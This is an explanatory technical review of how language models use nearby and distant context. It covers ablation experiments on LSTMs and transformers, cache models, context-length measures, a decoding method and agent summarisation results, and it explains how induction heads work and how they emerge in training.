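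Speech recognition researchers had already built separate models for copying and topic. Iyer and Ostendorf (1996), in *Modeling Long Distance Dependence in Language*, compared a cache with a topic mixture. The mixture combines five trigram models, each trained mainly on one group of similar articles, and gives more weight to whichever best fits the words of the current sentence. On their evaluation text, a plain trigram model had a perplexity of 210. The cache and the topic mixture each lowered it to 175 alone and to 145 together, almost exactly what two independent reductions of one sixth would give. On a second set of text, the combined gain was slightly smaller than that. Copying and topic therefore contributed largely separate information.

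An LSTM has no separate parts for the two, so Khandelwal and colleagues sorted the words to be predicted into three classes: words that also occurred within the last 50 tokens, words that occurred in the context but only more than 50 tokens back, and, as a control, words that had not occurred in the context at all. The table gives the rise in perplexity on the Penn Treebank for the first two classes, compared with an unaltered context of 300 tokens.

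| Change to the context | Word occurred in the last 50 tokens | Word occurred only further back |
|---|---|---|
| Removing every earlier occurrence of the word | 9% | 2% |
| Replacing every earlier occurrence with another token | up to 14% | almost none |
| Removing all text more than 50 tokens back | 3.5% | 12% |

When a word had occurred only far back, removing that occurrence hardly affected the LSTM's prediction of the word, but removing all the text around it did. The LSTM must have been predicting such words mainly from the topic. For words that had occurred nearby, the pattern was reversed, which suggests that the LSTM copied at least some of them.

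Dropping a word also leaves a gap in a sentence, and the damaged grammar might account for part of the 9% rise. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the word with either the unknown-word token or a word of the same part of speech and similar frequency. The rise was larger with replacements, perhaps because a wrong word harms the LSTM's predictions more than a missing one, so the gap is an unlikely explanation. The location of the removed word could still contribute to the rise. Removing a nearby word disturbs the last 50 tokens, where the LSTM is sensitive to any change, while removing a distant word disturbs only text whose order doesn't affect its predictions. The nearby class also contains most occurrences of very common words like "the", which have almost always appeared within the last 50 tokens. Removing an unrelated word from the same place would show how much of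 the 9% comes from copying.

A later experiment suggests that the LSTM's copying is weak even at short range. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, tested a larger LSTM of the same design, with 182 million parameters, on short stories in which a character writes down a list of nouns and later reads it again. They compared the surprisal of the nouns in the two lists. Surprisal is the usual loss with a base-2 logarithm, so each halving of a word's probability adds 1 bit.

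With 26 tokens between the two lists of nouns, the LSTM's surprisal was about 5% lower on the second list, and only when the nouns belonged to one category, such as birds. With 4 tokens between them, surprisal also fell for lists of unrelated nouns, by 5% for three nouns and 4% for five. For lists from a single category, it fell by 12% for three nouns and 5% for ten. Reordering the second list made little difference, so the LSTM had not learned the order of the nouns.

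A 5% drop in surprisal raises a word's probability by more than 5%, but by far less than copying would. For a noun with a probability of 1 in 16,000, the drop is from 14 bits to 13.3, which raises the probability to about 1 in 10,000. A model that copied the list would have given each noun after the first one or two a probability near one, and GPT-2 came close to this on the same lists. Armeni and colleagues conclude that the LSTM keeps a fading gist of earlier words. Their result doesn't contradict the 9%, since words in a news story tend to recur in familiar settings and so are easier to predict than unrelated nouns in a list.

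### What the cache adds and which words it hurts

Khandelwal and colleagues then added a neural cache to the LSTM, which this time read all the preceding text. The cache held 500 words on the Penn Treebank and 3,875 on WikiText-2, close to the average document length in each. For words that had occurred in the last 50 tokens, removing the cache raised perplexity by 22% on the Penn Treebank and 32% on WikiText-2. For words that had occurred only further back, it raised perplexity by 28% and 53%.

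This result is stronger evidence that the LSTM underuses distant text than the shuffling or cutting experiments. The distant text clearly contained useful information, because a mechanism that only matches hidden states and copies words could extract it. The LSTM had read the same words but was much worse at predicting them. The mechanism also improved predictions of words that had appeared nearby, which shows that the LSTM's own copying was far from complete even over a few dozen tokens.

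The cache makes predictions worse for words that have not occurred before, which made up about 36% of the Penn Treebank text and 20% of WikiText-2. In a Wikipedia article about plane crash survivors hiding from guerrillas, the word "hours" in "hidden there for about two hours" had not appeared in the preceding passage, and the cache spread its probability thinly over many words. When the place name La Fortuna came up for a second time in an article about a Pacific storm, the cache concentrated its probability on a single word. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest letting the model ignore the cache when no word stands out, as the sentinel in the pointer model already allowed.

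The cache can also hurt words that it does contain. In the paper that introduced this LSTM, Merity and colleagues added up the change in loss for each word of the WikiText-2 validation text. Among ordinary words, the name "Meridian" improved most. It occurred 161 times, and the cache lowered its loss by an average of 6.6, which multiplies its probability by about 700. "Churchill" and "Blythe" also improved a great deal. The cache raised the loss on commas, full stops and function words. The loss on "the" rose by only about 0.017 per occurrence, but the word occurred 12,481 times. An LSTM already predicts such words well from the sentence, so giving the cache a share of the probability mostly makes a good prediction worse.

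The unknown-word token accounted for the largest share of the cache's total gain, roughly a tenth. Copying this token predicts only that some rare word comes next, not which one. This gain depends on how the dataset treats rare words and would disappear with a vocabulary that covered them.

The cache also helped this LSTM less than it had helped the weaker one of Grave's team. It lowered perplexity by 21% instead of 31% on WikiText-2 and by 8% instead of 12% on the Penn Treebank. Better training seems to have let the LSTM use more, though not all, of the information in the text.

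### How far the results hold

The LSTM was never trained on shuffled, shortened or thinned-out text, so each alteration removes information and also gives the LSTM a kind of text it has not learned to handle. Khandelwal and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know what an ordinary LSTM uses. They describe each measured drop in performance as an upper bound, because an LSTM trained on altered text would probably have a smaller drop.

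A small upper bound is much more informative than a large one. Shuffling the words beyond 50 tokens had almost no effect even though the shuffled text was unfamiliar, so the trained LSTM made almost no use of their order. By contrast, the 65% for dropped content words could come mostly from the text being unfamiliar. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) raise this objection to the whole method in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* When they trained transformers on the altered text, deleting whole classes of words worsened predictions much less than the same deletion did at test time.

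Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio had already run a similar experiment in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017). They trained LSTMs that read a fixed number of words before each prediction, starting from an empty memory each time. On the Penn Treebank, an LSTM with unlimited history reached a perplexity of 84. An LSTM that read 12 words reached 91, only 8% worse, while reading 8 words gave 95 and reading 4 words gave 104. Training on four words therefore raised perplexity by 24%, about as much as cutting the Stanford LSTM's context to 13 tokens did (25%). Chelba and colleagues estimated that an LSTM remembers about 9 to 13 words, far below 200.

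Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since the Stanford LSTM had learned with its memory carried over from earlier text but then had to start mid-sentence with an empty memory. The strength of the models probably matters too. Even with 13 tokens, the Stanford LSTM had a perplexity of about 74 on its held-out text, better than the 84 of Chelba's unlimited version on the test text. A stronger model may make more use of distant words and so get worse by a larger amount without them. Chelba and colleagues also tested a much larger corpus, One Billion Words, where a one-layer LSTM reached a perplexity of 49 with either 12 words or unlimited history. However, the sentences in that corpus are in random order, so earlier sentences could not help with prediction.

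A particular trained LSTM makes some use of about 200 tokens of text, while an LSTM needs 9 to 13 words to do nearly as well as one of ordinary strength. Neither figure is a property of English. Khandelwal and colleagues say that they found it hard to separate the model's behaviour from the characteristics of the language, because vocabulary size and training set size could both affect the results. They chose two different kinds of text to reduce the problem and proposed testing other kinds of model and other languages.

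The 2018 results come from LSTMs with at most 33 million parameters, trained on about two million words. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) repeated the shuffling at test time on a transformer and found the same 50-token limit on word order. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) found no such limit in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger transformer. Word order still improved the model's predictions at distances approaching 1,000 tokens. The benefit per token was roughly inversely proportional to distance, so a word 500 tokens back contributed about a tenth as much as one 50 tokens back.

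## How much nearby text transformers need

The LSTM in the 2018 experiment used only a couple of hundred tokens, but a transformer can attend to any token in its context. If a transformer also predicts about as well without most of those tokens, either earlier text rarely contains anything useful for prediction, or the model did not learn to use it.

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, asked how few recent tokens a transformer needs to predict the next one. They defined the minimal context length as the smallest number of immediately preceding tokens with which the model still ranks the next token first and gives it a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up's. Suppose the next word is "band". If the model, given only the last 32 tokens, assigns "band" a probability of 0.35 and "man" 0.30, the lead is too small. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.20 with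 48 tokens, the minimal context length is 48.

The experiment tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral Instruct and Qwen2) on six kinds of document. The short documents were Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles, cut to their first 1,000 tokens. The long ones were US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The experiment used 100 documents of each kind and 100 positions per document, keeping only positions where the model predicted the next token correctly and with a clear lead. At each position, the model first had access to only the last 32 tokens. This window then grew by 16 tokens at a time in short documents and 64 in long ones until the prediction succeeded. Older tokens stayed in place but were hidden from attention, so every visible token kept its original position number.

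Among sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from the long documents, 75 to 80% needed at most the last 96 tokens. In long documents, each doubling of the required length cut the number of cases to between a quarter and a third, and in short documents the decline was steeper. Vakilian and colleagues found the same pattern in Wikipedia articles in eight languages, in code, mathematics and medical text, and in smaller Llama models. Whole words and the first pieces of words gave much the same results as later pieces, so the pattern is not explained by word endings that a model can predict from little context, such as "ments" after "est" and "ablish".

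### What the 96-token figure leaves out

The 78% figure describes the easier part of the text, because the researchers kept only positions that the model already predicted correctly. If half of all positions passed this filter, 78% of those would be only 39% of the text. The filter would remove words that no reader could guess, but also words that the model could have predicted if it had used a sentence 4,000 tokens back. The result therefore supports the claim that nearby text is often enough, but it doesn't show whether models neglect distant text.

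The window sizes are also coarse. A position that needed only the previous word got the same score, 32, as one that needed 30 tokens. In the long documents, the next window was 96 tokens, so a position that needed 35 counted as needing 96.

Ranking the right token first is also easier than giving it as much probability as the model would with the full context. Suppose a model gives "band" a probability of 0.9 and "man" 0.1 with the full context, but 0.6 and 0.4 with only the last 32 tokens. The short window is enough to pass the test because "band" still ranks first, but the loss on "band" rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

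Vakilian and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure that compares whole next-token distributions. It looks for the shortest window whose distribution is close to the one from the full context, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M,

distance = √( ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M) ),

where the sums run over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 0.25 for the two in the "band" example. Vakilian and colleagues tried limits of 0.2 and 0.1, and the 32-token window fails both. The table compares the two measures for Llama 3.

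| Text | Window | Right token ranked first with a clear lead | Whole distribution close to the full-context one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

Short windows were still the most common with a limit of 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, window lengths were spread much more evenly, and some positions needed nearly the whole context, mostly in short sequences. Part of the difference comes from the decoding method, because Vakilian and colleagues usually applied nucleus sampling before comparing the distributions. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. In the "band" example, it removes "man" from the full-context distribution but not from the short-window one, which increases the distance between them from 0.25 to 0.40.

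By this stricter measure, text more than 96 tokens back noticeably changed Llama 3's prediction at 64% of positions in government reports. These changes may have made the predictions worse, so they don't show that the distant text helped.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how often distant text clearly helps. Vakilian and colleagues labelled positions where the true token had a probability of at least 0.37 with the full context and was at least 7.4 times as probable as with only the last 32 tokens. They used these labels to test a detector that flags a position when the 32-token and full-context distributions are far apart. On 5,000 samples from government reports, with contexts of 100 to 1,000 tokens, the detector flagged 95.4% of the labelled positions and 11.4% of the others, and 29.6% of its flags were correct. These rates imply that about 5% of the positions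 had the label. Making a token 7.4 times as probable lowers its loss by 2, so the gains at these positions alone would lower the average loss by about 0.1 and perplexity by about 9%. Distant text can therefore matter to the average loss even when most predictions depend mainly on nearby text.

### Gains from thousands of tokens back

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters that reads up to 8,192 tokens, on PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. The model's overall perplexity stopped falling once it had about 2,000 tokens of context, and only a few kinds of token gained from more. About a tenth of the tokens measured had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and their perplexity kept falling up to 8,000 tokens of context. The perplexity of rare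 tokens fell only from about 1,200 to 1,180 by 5,000 tokens, then rose again.

Some of these gains went slightly beyond copying. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" appeared 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10, so its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000. The model had evidently learned to continue the numbering from the previous chapter. Novels and other continuous books benefited from context up to about 5,000 tokens, more than magazines or textbooks did.

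Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, found gains at much greater distances. They gave three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens of context from six of the books. The average loss fell each time the context doubled. For YaRN, one of the models, it fell from 1.944 to 1.859, which lowers perplexity from 7.0 to 6.4, and the other two improved by similar amounts. The last doubling, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, lowered the loss by less than 0.01 in each model. The Routing Transformer probably stopped improving so much earlier because only two of its 22 layers could attend to text by content rather than by closeness.

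Each time the context doubled, 40 to 55% of tokens became more probable and 35 to 46% became less probable. The gap between these shares, only 3 to 10 percentage points, is better evidence of a benefit than the share that improved. If extra text made predictions fluctuate at random, about half of the tokens would still improve. Hu and colleagues, who counted changes of any size, take the results as a sign that a large share of tokens benefits from distant text, unlike in human writing, where they expect such links to be rare.

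The gains were larger for tokens whose surrounding phrase recurred in the added text. Hu and colleagues compared how often the five-token phrase ending in each token appeared in the added text and in the text the model already had. The rank correlation between the ratio of these two frequencies and the gain was between 0.31 and 0.53. Copying would produce such a correlation, but a phrase can also recur because a book has returned to the same subject.

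The models also became more confident with longer contexts, even when their top choice was wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may explain part of the fall in loss. Extra confidence alone lowers the average loss only if the model was underconfident before, because giving a wrong choice more probability leaves less for the right one.

### What distant text contributes

In the LSTM experiment, distant text acted mainly as a rough indication of topic. O'Connor and Andreas found that transformers can extract more from it. They trained a separate transformer for each kind of altered text and expressed the damage as a share of what the earlier text was worth:

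information lost = (loss with altered text − loss with full text) / (loss without the text − loss with full text)

The models used the GPT-2 design and were trained on WikiText-103. The researchers altered 512 tokens of earlier text and measured the loss separately for the first 256 tokens after that text and for the next 256. If the loss is 4.00 without the earlier text, 3.96 with it and 3.97 with an altered version, the alteration has removed a quarter of the usable information.

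| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | Information lost, next 256 tokens | Information lost, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words, keeping each group intact | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the same article | 55% | 69% |

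The last row tests the topic explanation directly. Older text from the same article is usually about the same subject, yet it helped less than half as much as the text it replaced. The benefit depended on which words had occurred and which words were near them. Shuffling everything destroys those local combinations and did the most damage at the greater distance, while reordering intact sentences did little harm.

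Nouns carried much of the information. Keeping only the nouns lost 20% of it over the first 256 tokens, and keeping nouns and verbs lost 13%. At the greater distance, models that saw only content words did slightly better than models that saw the full text. Deleting words cannot add information, so O'Connor and Andreas attribute this to overfitting, in which the full-text models had learned quirks of the training set.

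These percentages are shares of a small gain, since going from 256 to 768 tokens of context lowered perplexity by only about 4%. An alteration that removes 84% of the information therefore worsens predictions only slightly on average. This is how transformers can use the order of distant words and still predict most tokens from nearby text.

### Cases where the model misses what the text offers

Sun and colleagues copied the sequence the model was about to predict and pasted it into the context at different distances. Perplexity on the sequence was very low when the copy was within the last 512 tokens. When it was more than 2,000 tokens back, the model gained nothing from it, even though the copy matched the sequence word for word. This model had little long-range attention, however, so the full-attention transformers that Godey and Artzi trained are a better guide to the usual design.

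Vakilian and colleagues tested whether newer models neglect earlier context by trying to correct the neglect. They expect trained models to favour tokens that fit the last sentence, because most training text needs only local context. Their decoding method, TaBoo (targeted boosting), makes two predictions for each token, one from the full context and one from the last 32 tokens. If the two distributions are close, it changes nothing. Otherwise it multiplies the probability of every token that is at least 0.05 more probable with the full context by a fixed factor, then rescales the distribution.

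Suppose a model is answering a question about a story in which the culprit, Elena, appeared only near the beginning. With the full context, it gives "Elena" a probability of 0.3, "the" 0.4 and "a" 0.3. With only the last 32 tokens, it gives "the" and "a" 0.5 each. Only "Elena" is more likely with the longer context, so its score is multiplied by a factor of 2, to 0.6. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.46 for "Elena", 0.31 for "the" and 0.23 for "a".

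The table shows the effect of TaBoo on two question-answering tests. NarrativeQA has questions about stories, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. Each model generated five answers per question by nucleus sampling. Scores are F1 word overlap with the reference answer, out of 100. Each cell gives the score without TaBoo, then with it.

| Model | NarrativeQA, average | NarrativeQA, best of five | HotpotQA, average | HotpotQA, best of five |
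|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.1 → 24.1 | 36.8 → 44.9 | 25.2 → 32.8 | 51.8 → 56.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 → 32.0 | 48.8 → 53.5 | 29.2 → 33.1 | 56.3 → 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7 → 35.3 | 49.7 → 55.2 | 33.0 → 37.1 | 60.1 → 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 33.6 → 38.5 | 53.1 → 53.6 | 59.4 → 63.2 | 80.5 → 79.2 |

TaBoo raised the average score in every case. On a third test with only 150 questions, it raised scores by 1 to 2.5 points, close to the margin of error. It also beat context-aware decoding, an older method, in 10 of 11 comparisons. Context-aware decoding amplifies the difference between predictions with and without the context at every token, whereas TaBoo acts only where the two predictions differ enough. The extra prediction takes 35 to 67 milliseconds, or 6 to 8% of the running time at 6,000 tokens.

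Some of this gain may come from less random sampling rather than better use of distant text. Boosting a token that already has a fair probability makes sampling less random, much as lowering the temperature does, and so produces fewer stray answers. On HotpotQA, three of the four models had a higher average with TaBoo but a slightly lower best score, which would be expected if their answers had mainly become more alike. On NarrativeQA the best scores rose too, by about 5 to 8 points in three models, which is better evidence that the models had underweighted something in the story. A comparison with plain sampling at a lower temperature would help separate the two effects.

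A model might also underweight earlier text because nearby words suggest a different continuation. In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) studied such conflicts using sentences that take an unexpected turn, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They compared the model's next-token distribution with two simple predictors, a local one that used only the last word and a global one that used all the text before it, averaging over the words that could have stood in the last word's place.

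A mixture of the local and global predictors fitted the models best. In the best version, each candidate's score is its local probability raised to one power times its global probability raised to another. With both powers at one half, a word with a local probability of 0.4 and a global probability of 0.1 gets a score of √(0.4 × 0.1), or 0.2, before rescaling. Models trained on English were closer to the local predictor, while those trained on Finnish or Chinese were closer to the global one. Bau and Andreas could not link this difference to word order or word structure. Randomly replacing input words during training tended to make the models rely slightly more on the earlier sentence, and randomly switching off parts of their internal states made them rely slightly more on the last word.

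These were small models, with two layers for the human languages, and "local" here means a single word. The experiment shows that one odd word does not make a model discard the rest of the sentence, but it cannot show that either source gets too little weight, because the sentences have no correct continuation.

### Recency inside the network

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured the recency effect in each layer of four transformers, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. They used layer conductance, which estimates how much the final prediction depends on the hidden state at each position in a given layer. To separate the effect of a word's position from that of the word itself, they slid a ten-word window along each text so that every word appeared at every position in the window.

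In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions accounted for 30 to 40% of the total weight, compared with the 20% expected if all positions mattered equally. Their share grew with depth, and in the final layer nearly all the weight was on the last word. Scrambling the words hardly changed this pattern. Words such as "of" and "the" mattered more when they were recent, while nouns and verbs kept more of their weight at the start of the window.

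The transformer's design makes the rise towards the final layer unavoidable, so it is not evidence of a strong bias against earlier text. The output layer reads only the vector at the last position, so anything useful from earlier positions must have moved there by then. Even if a name at the start of the window decided the prediction, the final layer would still assign all the importance to the last word. Rahimi and colleagues expected this result. The shares in the early layers are more informative and show a moderate preference for recent words. With windows of 50 words, the middle positions counted for less than the beginning and the end. The experiment did not cover distances of thousands of tokens, where neglect of earlier text would matter most.

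### Long tasks with a short context

Whether a model needs distant text word for word affects how much it costs to run. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, November 2026) reports that on three open models, generating a token with a context window of 256,000 tokens costs 3.6 to 7 times as much as with one of 16,000. The paper also reports how AI agents perform long tasks when their context stays short. When an agent's conversation reached a set length, the model wrote a summary of the task, its plan and the facts it still needed. It then started a new conversation with only the task and that summary, which is called compaction.

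The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The first two models are commercial, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other three are open-weight.

| Model | Full history | Limit of 48,000 tokens | Limit of 32,000 tokens | Limit of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
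| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0 | 49.2 | 40.4 | 3.6 |

Across six benchmarks of this kind, the two commercial models' scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points. The models did nearly as well when they wrote a new summary after every action, which kept the typical context below 10,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of tasks this way and GPT 5.6 Sol solved 82.4%. Qwen 3 Coder Next's score fell sharply, mostly because its wordy output left little room for work between summaries.

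The looser limits were a weak test. With full history, the median SWE-bench conversation was only 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, so most tasks finished without any compaction at a limit of 48,000. The results at 16,000 tokens are more informative, though even that limit is about 170 times the 96 tokens in Vakilian's study, and it includes the model's own summary of everything earlier. On FRAMES, where agents combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, both models lost 1 to 4 points at every limit. So these agents still needed some of the information in the old text, but not the full text.

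Belcak and colleagues also tested questions about long documents. The model either received the whole text or searched it in files, reading only the passages it chose. On RULER, which hides answers in 256,000 or 500,000 tokens of text, GPT 5.6 Sol found 65.5% of the answers when given the whole text and 96.4% when it searched. Its context window holds over a million tokens, so when given the whole text it had all the answers in its context and still missed about a third of them. Claude Opus 4.5 found 62.5% and 95.7%, but these figures are hard to interpret because its context window holds only 200,000 tokens, less than any of these documents.

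Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar gap on text that did fit in its context. On questions about sets of documents averaging 100,000 tokens, it scored 65% with all the documents in context and 84% when it searched them, while GPT 5.6 Sol improved only from 82% to 83%. Searching gave the models several steps to work on each question, which may account for some of the gain. Searching also put the relevant passage within a few thousand tokens of the answer.

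## Induction heads, the attention heads that continue earlier phrases

A transformer can finish a phrase from much earlier in its context, and researchers have traced much of this ability to induction heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic discovered these heads by studying transformers with only one or two layers (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). The models had no feed-forward layers, the parts of an ordinary transformer that process each position separately, so it was possible to follow every path from the input tokens to the output scores.

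### The circuit on the sequence A B C A B

In the context A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token, a model that continues the earlier phrase should predict C. The circuit that does this needs two heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head, which attends mainly to the position just before its own and adds that token's identity to the vector already at its own position. Each position then holds information about both its own token and the one before it.

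| Position | Token | Preceding token, written in by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

At position 5, the induction head, which is in a later layer, has to pick out position 3. Its query at position 5 represents the current token, B. Its key at each earlier position represents the preceding token, shown in the last column. The query matches the key at position 3, the only earlier position that comes right after a B, so the head attends there.

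The head passes on a third vector, the value. In an induction head, the value represents the attended position's own token, so the head carries C to position 5 and raises C's logit. Position 3 can have a key about B and a value about C because the head computes the two with separate weights. Elhage and colleagues call the shifted key the central trick of the circuit.

Suppose the match at position 3 scores 5 and the other four positions score 0. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 148 for position 3 and 1 for each of the others, so position 3 gets 97% of the attention. If the head then adds 6 to the logit of C, the odds of C rise by a factor of about 400, which would raise a probability from 0.01 to 0.80, for example. When nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing to the logits.

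Once the model has written C, the same steps lead from C to the A at position 4, and from A to B. The circuit can therefore reproduce a phrase of any length, and it can also contribute to repetition loops. It works whatever the tokens are. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right positions, although the model could not have learned from its training text which token came next.

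### Why one layer is not enough

An attention score depends on only two vectors, one from the current position and one from the earlier position. In the first layer, the vector at position 3 contains C and perhaps its position, but nothing about the B before it. A first-layer head therefore cannot single out a position that follows a B.

One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. These heads attended to a token based only on whether it could plausibly follow the current one. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". After an "R", a head can attend back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

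Such a head learns which tokens to attend to separately from what to predict, which causes errors. If it raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". An induction head avoids this kind of error because it uses what followed the current token earlier in the text.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that GPT-2 seems to have a second version of the circuit. At the second B, the earlier head attends to the first B and copies its position number. The induction head then adds one to that number and attends to position 3. This version also needs two layers, because the induction head can't act until the earlier head has found the first B.

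### Matching on several tokens

A single matching token is often ambiguous. If the context is A B C D B E A B, then both C and E have followed B, and a head that matches only one token divides its attention equally between them. The sequence A B has occurred earlier only before C, so a head that also matched the token before B would favour C.

Each position can also hold that information if an earlier head attends a little further back than the previous token. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in some two-layer models. Suppose a match on the preceding token scores 5, and a match on the one before it adds 3. Then C scores 8 and E scores 5. Because the softmax is exponential, each additional matching token multiplies a position's weight, here by about 20, so C gets 95% of the attention that the two share. Similarly, each matching word in the earlier calculation multiplied the odds of a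 repeat by ten.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much of a real circuit these rules explain. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Scherlis describes replacing the attention of each head in a two-layer model with an exact rule. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" prevented 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a rule that allowed only exact one-token matches prevented about 65% of the increase, and adding two-token matches raised this to about 75%. The remaining quarter of the induction head's contribution came from something else, perhaps partial or approximate matches.

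Larger models also have heads that help the induction heads choose among matches. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on sequences in which a hidden context determines which token follows which. The output of some heads revealed this context. When that output was set to zero, the models predicted less accurately, and their induction heads attended to the right token less often. Removing the same number of other heads did much less damage, and almost none in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model.

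### Two scores for finding induction heads

Reading the circuit from the weights of a large model is hard, so the Anthropic group defined induction heads by their behavior on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes from each token to the tokens that followed the same token in earlier repeats. In A B C A B, this is the share that the second B gives to C. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to other tokens.

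The random sequence matters because, in ordinary text, a head could score well just by attending to words that usually come next. Tom Lieberum found heads that fit the definition in the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

Later experiments mostly rely on the prefix-matching score alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) justifies this by citing an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads from a large model in order of copying score, lowest first. The model's total capacity for copying fell almost linearly from the start, so nearly every head copies a little. Far fewer heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so the prefix-matching score is better for identifying induction heads.

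### Their sudden appearance in training

The Anthropic group followed 34 transformers through training, from models with a single layer to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured how well a model used its context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap rose to roughly 0.4, where it stayed. With a gap of 0.4, a model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

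Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, which for the large models was the first 1 or 2% of training. The otherwise smooth training loss curve had a visible bump during this window. One-layer models showed neither the bump nor any induction heads, and their use of context never improved much.

The changes in individual predictions also look like copying. In the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the model became much better during this window at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. General improvement at English would be unlikely to make this mistake more common.

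Even so, two things that appear together may have a common cause. The models might have learned a general ability to combine heads from different layers at this point, which would produce induction heads along with other useful circuits. The timing is also weaker evidence for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, than for the small models, which had 200.

The group therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In these "smeared key" models, the key at each position is a trained mixture of its own key and the previous position's:

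key used at j = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

This gives a single layer the shifted key that normally requires an earlier head. With it, a one-layer model went through the sudden improvement, and a two-layer model did so sooner than usual. The experiment shows that the shifted key is enough to cause the improvement in small models. It is weaker evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

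The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how well large models use context, since it was about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens.

### Why the heads form all at once

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this change in a model simple enough for proofs, with two layers of one head each. The model received a list of items with their labels, then one of the items again, and had to give that item's label. Muşat and colleagues proved that if all weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is.

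In their experiments, only three of the 19 grew large, and each corresponded to one step of the circuit. The first makes each label attend to the item before it. The second makes the final item attend to the label that now carries information about the same item, and the third makes the output layer read out the retrieved label. When they allowed only these three to change, training followed almost the same course but was slightly faster.

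None of the three steps helps much without the others. The match cannot work until each label carries its item, and finding the right label doesn't help if the output layer doesn't use it. This is probably why the loss stays nearly flat for a while and then drops quickly. Muşat and colleagues also proved that the time until the circuit forms grows with the square of the context length, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long. The proof assumes an idealised form of training in which only the three useful numbers can change.

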